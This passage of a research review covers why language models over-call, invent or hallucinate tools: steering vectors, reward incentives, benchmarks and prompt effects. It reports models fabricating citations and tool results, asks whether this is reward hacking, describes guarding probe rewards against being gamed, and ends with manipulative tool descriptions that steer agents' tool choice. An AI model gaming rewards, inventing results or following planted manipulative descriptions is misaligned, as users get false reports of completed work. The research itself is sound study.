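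Features more active on analysis prompts accounted for about twice as much of the total as features more active on execution prompts (9.54 against 4.79). One of the analysis features, in layer 23, was most active on requests to discuss or explore, and its direction matched tokens such as "none", "neither" and "nothing". The researchers interpret such features as a signal that no tool is needed.

The test of this interpretation was to switch off the five strongest suppressing features, out of 655,360 in the four layers. The call rate on analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When random features were switched off instead, the rate was 2.5%. The five features therefore suppress calls, but they are only part of the mechanism, because about three-quarters of the analysis prompts still led to text rather than a call.

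A larger intervention gives better evidence that calling is the default. The researchers swapped the outputs of all the MLP blocks in layers 20 to 23 between the analysis and execution runs of each pair, which moved each run's state about three-quarters of the way along μ towards the other's. After the swap, the model called a tool 95% of the time on analysis prompts and still did so 93% of the time on execution prompts. The state apparently has to be close to the analysis end before the model stops calling.

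The same experiment shows that the call rate depends on more than the position along μ. After the exchange, the researchers restored the rest of the execution prompts' hidden states but left the position along μ unchanged, and the call rate fell from 93% to 58%.

Analysis verbs don't suppress calls in every setting either. When `write_file` was available, requests beginning with "Review" led to a call 4% of the time and those beginning with "Write" 100% of the time. When the tool was `submit_review`, the rates were 100% for "Review" and 34% for "Write". The decision therefore depends on whether the tool fits the request. The researchers report only the model's behaviour, so it is unclear whether the same features explain it.

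### The same pattern in seven models

Gong and colleagues repeated the analysis in six other models, with a new vector for each. In the table, the suppression ratio is the total contribution of features more active on analysis prompts, divided by that of features more active on execution prompts. A ratio above 1 means suppression contributes more to the gap. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Layer | Calls recovered by patching | Conversation calls stopped | Conversation calls induced | Suppression ratio |
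|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 36 | 100% | 61.3% | 83.0% | 3.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | 100% | 36.7% | 70.0% | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 of 40 | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 2.41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31 of 32 | 99.0% | 88.4% | 7.5% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31 of 32 | 100% | 91.3% | 69.0% | 1.30 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 25 of 40 | 100% | 75.0% | 92.0% | 1.61 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 35 of 40 | 93.5% | 95.5% | 45.0% | 2.11 |

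The suppression ratio exceeds 1 in every model, so the evidence for this account is not limited to Qwen3-8B. The patching results are weaker evidence for the two Qwen3.5 models, because layer 31 is their last layer and patching its input is almost certain to work. The vector's control over tool calls in conversations also varies considerably. Adding it to Qwen3.5-4B induced calls on only 7.5% of text turns, even though the researchers had built that model's prompt pairs from telecom conversations in the same benchmark.

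A compact state can still depend on a lot of computation. In Qwen3-8B, the researchers searched for a small circuit behind the decision and found 18 components that recovered the whole difference in score when patched at the same time, but random sets of 18 components recovered 98%. With another method, they had to keep 100,000 connections among 1,075 components to recover 81%. The tool-call vector is therefore best understood as the combined result of many computations, and an error in any of them could affect it.

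### A fixed offset towards calling

The tool-call vector comes from prompts where the right action is clear. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied over-calling with the When2Call benchmark, in which some requests require a tool call and others require the model to ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. Six models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families were right on 92% to 99% of the requests that needed a call, but on 2% to 42% of those that did not. In one case, a user asked for music on Spotify without naming a song or a device, and the model called the tool anyway.

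Suppose a hidden state contains some evidence for calling and some against it. If the model follows whichever is stronger, it should be undecided when the two are equal. Shi and colleagues proposed instead that the decision includes a fixed offset towards calling. The two possibilities correspond to different formulas:

without an offset: P(call) = σ(βm)

with an offset: P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

Here m is the evidence for calling minus the evidence against it, β is how strongly the decision depends on m, and β₀ is the offset. The first formula always gives a probability of 0.5 when m = 0. The second gives more than 0.5 there if β₀ is positive, and gives exactly 0.5 only at m = −β₀/β.

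To measure the margin m, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each model on a layer in the second half of the network and recorded its features at the last token of the prompt. They labeled features that were more active when the model then called a tool as call features, and those more active when it asked for information as no-call features. The margin is the average activation of the call features minus that of the no-call features. Five or fewer of these features usually predicted the model's choice about as well as the full hidden state did.

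All six models were more likely than not to call a tool when the two sets were equally active. In Qwen3.5-4B, measured at layer 25 of 32, β was 4.0 and β₀ about 2.1, so the probability of a call was 0.89 at m = 0 and fell to 0.5 only at m = −0.53. This agrees with the result of exchanging MLP outputs in Qwen3-8B, where calls stopped only when the state was far towards the no-call side.

Calls that should not have been made also had a smaller margin in favour of calling than correct calls did. This fits the offset account, in which a constant push towards calling matters most when the evidence is weak. The difference was slight in the two Gemma models.

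### What cancelling the offset achieves

If an offset causes over-calling, cancelling it should reduce the error. Shi and colleagues added a vector that weakened the call features and strengthened the no-call features, aiming to shift every margin by −β₀/β. They took the size of the shift from the fitted curve rather than finding it by trial, as in ordinary steering. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the correction.

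| Model | Call needed | No call needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0 → 91.8 | 37.8 → 51.1 | 69.8 → 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5 → 91.7 | 37.6 → 54.6 | 69.9 → 75.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 98.6 → 89.8 | 2.3 → 9.4 | 55.2 → 53.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2 → 99.2 | 5.6 → 5.6 | 57.1 → 57.0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91.7 → 86.7 | 34.7 → 45.9 | 66.0 → 68.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92.0 → 89.9 | 41.7 → 45.8 | 69.3 → 70.1 |

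The correction improved four of the six models overall. Gemma-3-4B barely changed, and Gemma-3-1B got worse. The largest gain was in Qwen3.5-9B, where the error rate on requests that needed no call fell from 62% to 45%. That is only about a quarter of the errors, so most of the over-calling has some other cause or needs a better correction.

The valid calls that the correction stopped were mostly borderline. Excluding Gemma-3-1B, the correction preserved 95.7% of the models' valid calls, and 97% of the valid calls it stopped came from the half with lower margins. The accuracy of tool names and arguments in the remaining calls hardly changed.

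The correction also worked without refitting on 100 requests from another benchmark, ACEBench. For the four Qwen and Ministral models, average accuracy rose from 58.5% to 71.5% on requests that needed no call and fell from 97.5% to 96.0% on those that needed one. Overall accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.8%, but an ordinary mean-difference vector reached 82.8%. Any well-aimed steering away from calling will usually help a model that calls too often, so these gains are weak evidence that the steering has to cancel an offset.

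### Is it really an offset?

Unequal weights could produce the same result. Let c be the average activation of the call features and n that of the no-call features, and suppose the model calls a tool whenever 2c is greater than n. This rule has no offset, but when c is 1, the model switches between calling and not calling at n = 2. Someone who looked only at the margin c − n would find a neutral point of −1 and infer an offset. Shi and colleagues calculated the margin in three ways, but none of these involved fitting a separate weight for each side to the model's decisions.

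The estimate may also depend on the mix of requests. In the data for Qwen3.5-4B, calls outnumbered requests for information by 1,889 to 419. Such an imbalance moves the fitted curve towards calling where the margin leaves the decision uncertain.

The direction of the result is fairly robust to other choices. When the researchers varied the autoencoders' layer, number of active features and random start, 34 of 36 versions showed a preference for calling at m = 0. The size of the preference is much less certain, since the probability of a call at m = 0 for Ministral-3-8B ranged from 0.43 to 0.91 across six versions.

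Even a real offset could come partly from the prompt. Requests in When2Call normally include tool descriptions and a call format, and in Qwen3-8B the scaffold alone made calls much more likely. An effect present in every prompt would appear as a constant in the fitted formula. Training after pretraining did not create the offset, at least in Qwen3.5-4B. The base version called a tool with a probability of 0.96 at m = 0, compared with 0.89 for the finished model.

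Whether a model calls tools too often or too rarely can depend on the task. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defined a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. With a calculator available for arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made a needless call on 38.2% of problems and missed a necessary one on 3.5%. With a search tool for factual questions, needless calls fell to 13.2% and missed calls rose to 17.9%. Missed calls are a more severe problem in some small models. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5 models often failed to call a tool even when a probe could detect from the hidden state that they needed one. These models may still have an offset towards calling, but it cannot explain the missed calls.

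### When the model reasons first

Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, so the decision whether to call a tool had to be ready at the last token of the prompt. A model that reasons first can write hundreds of tokens before it acts, any of which may change that decision.

Shi and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-4B with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy on requests that needed no call from 36.3% to 59.3%, while barely reducing accuracy on the others. The model still preferred to call at m = 0, with a call probability of 0.93, but the evidence shifted. On requests that needed no call, the average margin fell from −0.17 to −0.58, just past the neutral point of about −0.57. Reasoning therefore seems to reduce over-calling by strengthening the signal that information is missing, without removing the offset.

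A model's state before it starts reasoning can also affect the decision through the reasoning that follows. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the first token of reasoning, the probes predicted with an AUROC above 0.9 whether the model would call a tool. Steering with a mean-difference vector taken from the same point reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions at the greatest strengths tested, depending on the model, benchmark and direction of steering. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

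However, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports much weaker control over the action near the end of the reasoning. Adding a vector associated with a chosen action to the last dozen reasoning tokens produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing the whole hidden state at those tokens with one from another run redirected 20.8% of cases. Changing the written reasoning strongly affected the action. By that stage, the text may contain much of what determines the action, and a small edit to the hidden states doesn't change that text.

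### From controlling calls to causing wrong ones

The state that controls whether a model calls a tool does not necessarily cause its wrong calls. In the prompt pairs that Gong and colleagues used, both replies were reasonable, since saving a function requires the tool and discussing it does not. They also kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision. This was a sensible way to isolate the mechanism, but the excluded pairs may include many of the model's mistakes. If an earlier layer wrongly represents a request as complete when the city is missing, the tool-call vector may only be passing that mistake on.

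There is some evidence that the need for a tool and the decision to call one have separate internal signals. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that the need can be read before the reply begins, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in the six models studied. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. In the late layers, at the last token of the prompt, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles. This is weak evidence that the signals are separate, because unrelated vectors with this many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. But in most cases where the model made the wrong choice, the first probe had correctly identified whether it needed a tool, which suggests that the failure lies in the step from the need signal to the decision signal.

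The best support for a link to wrong calls comes from interventions that create or remove them. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was `set_volume`. The model correctly replied that it could not play music. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered it towards calling, it wrote in its reasoning that the tool only adjusted the volume but that this might be what the user wanted, and it set the volume to 100. So strong enough steering towards calling can produce an unsuitable call. Correcting the supposed offset prevented some errors that models had made without any intervention, but it prevented fewer than a third of the errors on requests that needed no call.

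Neither result shows that the tool-call vector found by Gong and colleagues has an abnormal value when Qwen3-8B makes a needless call. They measured only the first token of each reply, and did not check whether the calls they induced or stopped were appropriate, used the right tool or had valid arguments. A direct test would compare the state in needless and necessary calls on similar requests, then set it in both to the level typical of a correct text reply. If this stopped the needless calls but not the necessary ones, the state would be doing more than passing on decisions made elsewhere.

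## The case for training as the cause

A vector that starts and stops tool calls does not explain why a model would call tools too readily. Training may be the reason. The theoretical argument for this comes from work on factual questions, and Yin and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on tools.

### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model would produce errors after pretraining even if every sentence in its training data were true. They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A test for the simpler task draws half its items from the training distribution and half at random from E. Any language model can take this test if researchers count a statement as accepted whenever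 the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The two error rates are then related as follows:

err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_test is the share of test items the model gets wrong. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training distribution gives them.

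The proof considers the two ways of failing the test separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects true statements that make up some share of the training distribution, then when δ is small, it puts about the same share of its own probability on rejected statements. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest is on false ones.

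Suppose a model's training data contains nothing about one person's birthday. One date is true and 364 are false, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and misclassifies the half of the test items that have the true date. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random date is wrong.

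Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling some probabilities up or down. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

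"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a more specific prediction for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, because the number of facts seen once indicates how many the model has never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower, but the gap shrinks as the training data grows. In this example, the bound is 8% with a million training examples and 19% with a billion.

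The theorem builds on a 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that defines a fact in an unusual way. According to *Innovation* (2026), which extends that framework, a fact is any statement the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The newer bound also covers ordinary falsehoods, because it assumes that all the training text is true.

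Some errors have causes other than missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word and reliably gets the correct answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues classify V3's error as a poor fit between the model and the task. In this case, training a model to reason removes a hallucination.

### Why guessing scores better than declining

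A restaurant's address is the kind of arbitrary fact that a base model gets wrong, but the model in the Blue Elephant example had further training and could have declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that such training often fails to teach models to decline because the usual tests reward guessing. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

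Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. The expected scores are:

guess: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

decline: 0

Over 100 such questions, a model that guesses scores about 20 points and makes about 80 false statements, while a model that declines to answer scores zero and makes no false statements. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no more credit for declining than for a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

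OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the newer model but makes nearly three times as many errors. If each error subtracted 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

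Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to existing benchmarks and stating them in the question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability p of being right, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and the 20% guess is now worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so declining is better. With t = 0.2 the penalty is 0.25 points, and guessing and declining are worth the same.

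This argument shows which behaviour scores best, but it can't show that training produced it. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations; they matter only if developers train towards them or use similar rewards. In a talk three months later, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Vempala (2025) makes the stronger claim that post-training itself penalises "I don't know" as much as an error.

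### What happens when the reward changes

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for signs of such an incentive in released models. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no sources. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the three base models.

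A scoring model given only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. An evaluator who counted sources without checking them would therefore reward the models that fabricate more. However, post-training did not raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, as Naboulsi had predicted it would. He concludes that the models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including the instruction to cite, and that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

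In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on factual questions under two different rewards. They used GRPO, which reinforces replies that score above their group's average. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer.

Declining scores no higher than a wrong answer under the accuracy-only reward, so it falls below the group's average as soon as one reply is right. Under the three-way reward, declining scores above average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 50%.

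The table gives hallucination rates in percent on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with accuracy in brackets. "Retrieval" means the prompt included documents found by search.

| Model | Before training | Accuracy-only reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 (30.6) | 64.5 (35.3) | 8.7 (24.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval | 38.4 (49.0) | 45.3 (53.7) | 17.3 (50.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5 (40.1) | 57.2 (42.8) | 16.3 (38.7) |
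| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | 43.5 (48.8) | 39.5 (60.3) | 19.4 (56.6) |

With the accuracy-only reward, models almost stopped declining to answer, and hallucination rose in three of the four cases. The three-way reward lowered hallucination in all four. Only the reward differed between the two training runs, so this is good evidence that the reward affects how often a model hallucinates. The evidence is about factual answers, so it does not show that models invent tools for the same reason.

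### Is the architecture to blame instead?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) accept that incentives affect a model's style but attribute hallucination to the transformer itself. They argue that a transformer must always produce a continuation and contains no representation of what it knows, so no reward can teach it when to decline. They report that an external program prevented every false answer in their experiments by checking each answer against a structured set of facts and blocking the ones that failed.

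The results of Wei and colleagues are hard to reconcile with this view. Without retrieval, training with the three-way reward cut Llama's hallucination rate by 63% and left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 38.7%. If the model had no information about which answers were likely to be wrong, it would have declined at random and lost 63% of its correct answers too, reducing its accuracy to about 15%. "I don't know" is also a continuation like any other, and work on Claude's default refusal and on H-Neurons has found signals that could help to trigger it, some of them already present after pretraining. The external checker's ability to block wrong answers using a database of correct facts does not show that training can't reduce them.

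Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats the parts of a model, such as its attention heads, as bidders competing to influence the answer. He proves that when they compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can meet four requirements at once: representing their knowledge truthfully, adding no extra confidence, keeping every relevant part involved, and giving the best possible answer. Training cannot remove this conflict where the theorem's conditions hold. But Karpowicz defines hallucination as excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer, and he notes that the theorem does not cover every model or query. The theorem is compatible with training that greatly reduces the number of false statements.

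### Two tests for missing tools

Yin and colleagues built SimpleToolHalluBench to test whether training has a similar effect on tool use. The benchmark covers 296 tools and has two tasks, each with one request per tool.

- **No-Tool-Available.** The request names a tool, but the prompt offers none. The Blue Elephant request is an example.
- **Distractor-Tool.** The request describes a need without naming a tool, and the prompt offers one irrelevant tool. In one case, a user needed to run a DNA analysis script and the only tool was `adjust_vehicle_route`. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly replied that it had no suitable function.

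ChatGPT-4o wrote the requests, and two annotators removed those that a model could partly answer from memory. No request can be completed, so the right response is always to say so. A model that declined everything would score perfectly, so Yin and colleagues also measured how well models used available tools.

DeepSeek-R1 judged the replies. It was instructed to count a reply as a hallucination if the model claimed that the tool exists, used it or invented a new one. It was also told to count direct answers, on the grounds that the answer should have come from a tool. This is reasonable for requests that no model can answer from memory, but the rate therefore includes ordinary made-up facts as well as invented tools.

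The judge's instructions also exempt replies that only illustrate how the tool would be used, but these can be hard to distinguish from hallucinations. When a user asked for a transfer of $500 with a tool called `transfer_money`, a tool-trained model wrote the function call as a line of code and added that it "will transfer $500". This reply counts as a hallucination, although it doesn't say that the money has moved. Yin and colleagues checked some judgements by hand and found that the vast majority agreed with human ones, but they don't give a figure.

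### More reasoning, more invented tools

In the ReCall model, which Yin and colleagues trained on the SynTool problems, the hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% without tools and from 54.7% to 100% with a distractor. Worse instruction following does not fully explain the increase, because the model's score on IFEval, which tests that ability, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. Its score on a test of multi-step tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

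Both hallucination rates also rose in the model trained on GSM8K as its accuracy in mathematics improved. This is the same model whose representations of tool requests had changed so much, as measured by CKA.

One possible reason, which follows from the incentive argument, is that a model never earns a reward for declining when it trains on SynTool or GSM8K. Every SynTool problem comes with the tools needed to solve it, and every GSM8K problem has an answer. Training on either set could therefore weaken the habit of declining, even if reasoning is not the cause.

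Yin and colleagues also compared existing models with and without extra reasoning. The table gives their hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Comparison | No tool available | Distractor tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard → distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard → distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off → on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
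| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off → on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | Standard → reasoning version | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (2507) | Standard → reasoning version | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| DeepSeek, 671B | V3 → R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | Standard → reasoning version | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

Distillation trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, here the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. All 16 comparisons differ in the same direction, which chance is unlikely to explain, but several of the individual differences are small. For Qwen3-8B without tools, 4.1% is 12 requests and 5.4% is 16. For Kimi-K2, the counts are 3 and 13.

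Each of the two comparisons uses the same weights with thinking off and on, so training can't fully explain a difference between the two modes. The text that the model wrote before acting did change. Of the four differences in these two rows, only the rise from 36.2% to 56.8% is clearly larger than chance would produce. It comes from the Distractor-Tool task, where Yin and colleagues used different prompts for reasoning models and other models. The prompt for reasoning models told them to think first and then call functions "if needed", while the other prompt asked for function calls without thinking first. In the No-Tool-Available task, both kinds of model received the same one-line prompt, and the difference for Qwen3-8B was only four requests.

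Differences between model families are often larger than those between reasoning and standard versions. Qwen2.5-7B hallucinated on 34.8% of requests without tools and Qwen3-8B on 4.1%, although the two are almost the same size, received the same prompt, and did not use reasoning. The reasoning version of Kimi-K2 hallucinated on 4.4% of these requests, far less often than the standard Llama-3.1-8B. These results support the view that training matters a great deal, but they suggest that other parts of training matter more than learning to reason.

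### Was it the reasoning or the amount of learning?

To separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning in general, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SynTool again with the same data, reward and settings, but without asking it to write out its reasoning. The table compares this run with the original model, the ReCall run and two remedies they applied to the ReCall model. The reward in the table measures success on SynTool problems that were not in the training data.

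| Model | No tool available | Distractor tool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning (ReCall) | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| ReCall, added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall, preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

When no tool was available, the hallucination rate rose by 6.6 percentage points without written reasoning and by 55.4 points with it. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning, not with reinforcement learning as such.

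The two runs also differ in how much the model learned. The reward rose by 0.06 without reasoning and by 0.23 with it. If the hallucination rate increased in proportion to the reward, the run without reasoning would have reached about 49% with no tool and 67% with a distractor, but it reached 41.4% and 63.6%. Reasoning may therefore have its own effect on requests without tools, but the amount of learning could explain nearly all of the difference on requests with a distractor. This estimate is rough because the increase need not be proportional and the distractor rate could not go above 100%.

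A fairer comparison would use a version of the reasoning model from earlier in its training, when its reward was also 0.28. Yin and colleagues saved a version every 100 steps, so they could make this comparison without training anything new. If the early version hallucinated much more than 41.4% of the time without tools, reasoning would be a better explanation than the amount of learning.

### What the remedies cost

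Yin and colleagues first tried to reduce the ReCall model's hallucinations by instructing it not to use any tools that the prompt had not provided. With no tools available, this lowered the hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. The rest of the prompt may partly explain the weak effect. In the example they print, the added instruction comes after several lines telling the model to call functions, with an empty space where the tool list should be. The original No-Tool-Available prompt had none of these lines.

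They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely. The pairs favored admitting that a tool was missing over inventing a result, and using an available tool over refusing needlessly. The hallucination rate without tools fell to 55.8%, and the reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The training thus undid about three-fifths of the increase in hallucination, but also about half the gain in reward.

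Yin and colleagues conclude from these results that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". Two remedies applied to one model can't establish that. The loss of utility may come from the particular pairs of replies, or from correcting the tendency afterwards instead of preventing it. Their limitations section lists methods they did not try, including new kinds of reward.

On factual questions, the loss depends heavily on the method. Wei and colleagues compared their three-way reward with R-Tuning, which trains a model to write "I don't know" for any question it got wrong in all 256 attempts. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Yin and colleagues also used. The figures are averages over four benchmarks without retrieval.

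| Training | Hallucination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 22.7% |
| R-Tuning | 11.3% | 9.8% |
| Three-way reward | 12.9% | 18.6% |
| Accuracy-only reward | 70.6% | 28.6% |

Both methods removed about four-fifths of the hallucinations, but R-Tuning lowered accuracy by 12.9 points and the three-way reward lowered it by only 4.1. For Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval, the three-way reward raised average accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4% and reduced hallucination from 54.1% to 18.8%. Reducing hallucination therefore does not have to make a model less accurate.

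In all four combinations of model and retrieval setting, the accuracy-only reward still produced an average accuracy 6 to 10 points higher than the three-way reward. Some of those extra points must be lucky guesses, which a model misses out on when it declines to answer because it is unsure, so the difference in score overstates the loss in ability. Researchers could test whether the same holds for tools by adding requests with missing tools to the SynTool problems and rewarding the model for declining them.

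### Using internal signals as the reward

Rewarding truthfulness requires checking each claim, which is expensive for long answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this checking with probes. They asked Gemma-3-12B for long factual answers and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with a web search. They trained probes on Gemma's hidden states to predict Gemini's verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep it, retract it or correct it. Further probes scored the retraction or correction, and that score became part of the reward. Scoring a reply this way was about 90 times cheaper than using Gemini.

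If a probe reads the hidden states of the model being trained against it, the model could learn to change those states while making the same false claims. To avoid this, Prasad and colleagues ran the finished text through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the probes there. The trained model could then raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, although it might still learn wordings that the probes misclassified. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a similar precaution in a system that answers from retrieved documents. The reward comes from a small scoring model that reads the strength of attention-head outputs and stays frozen throughout training.

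Prasad and colleagues' complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model being more truthful in its first drafts. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, because later claims then followed a corrected passage. The corrections themselves removed the other 13. The original model, with no extra training, hallucinated roughly 31% less when the probes flagged its claims and it inserted its own corrections.

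## The case for the prompt as the cause

Training can make a model prone to errors, but the prompt often determines whether a particular request produces one. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one part of the prompt and leave the model unchanged. They show that ordinary features of a prompt can make a model call a tool it doesn't need or choose one that can't do the task. Instructions added to prevent these errors have been much less successful at changing the model's behavior.

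### What the scaffold contributes

The Qwen3-8B scaffold consisted of role instructions, a description of the `write_file` tool and a format template. Gong and colleagues removed different parts of it and ran 200 programming tasks with each version, using either a neutral verb such as "handle" or an analysis verb such as "discuss". The table gives the average probability that the reply began with the token that opens a tool call.

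| Scaffold | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| No tool description | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Tool description replaced with neutral text of equal length | 0.731 | 0.155 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| No format template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

The format template alone made a tool call almost certain, even when the request was only for a discussion, and without it the model made almost no calls. The tool description made the model more sensitive to the wording of the request. Replacing the description with neutral text preserved part of this effect, so both the content of the description and the length of the prompt seem to matter.

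A prompt that contains only the format template lists no tools, so any call would have to name a tool that the prompt doesn't offer. Gong and colleagues recorded only the first token, so we don't know what names would have followed. Still, the result is direct evidence that a prompt can prime a model to invent a tool. A developer could accidentally create much the same situation if the software that fills in the tool list returned an empty list. The instruction that had so little effect in "The Reasoning Trap" was added to a similar prompt.

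The template has this effect only when the model is given a task. With the complete scaffold in place, the model made no tool calls in response to an empty message, a greeting or an unrelated question. It made one 32.3% of the time when given a programming task that contained no verb.

The measurement also counts only calls in the official format, so the Blue Elephant reply would have counted as no call. Removing the template can therefore stop formatted calls while the model still invents results.

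The scaffold affects the decision through the model's internal state, so how strongly the format template promotes a tool call depends on the rest of the prompt. Gong and colleagues found three attention heads, in layers 29 and 33 of 36, that attended more to the template after execution verbs than after analysis verbs, even though the template was identical. One of these heads added 24.6 to the logit of the call token on execution prompts and 11.1 on analysis prompts. When the researchers added the tool-call vector on analysis prompts, that head's contribution rose to 24.4.

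### How descriptions affect the choice of tool

The prompt also influences which tool a model calls. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took requests that needed one tool and added a second tool that differed only in its description. In one test, the second tool's description ended by claiming that the tool was the most effective for the purpose and should be called whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used this tool correctly 7.5 times as often as the original, and Qwen2.5-7B 7.8 times as often. Some edits worked mainly on one model. A claim that the tool was "actively maintained" gave it a 4.3 to 1 advantage with GPT-4.1 but only 1.8 to 1 with Qwen2.5-7B.

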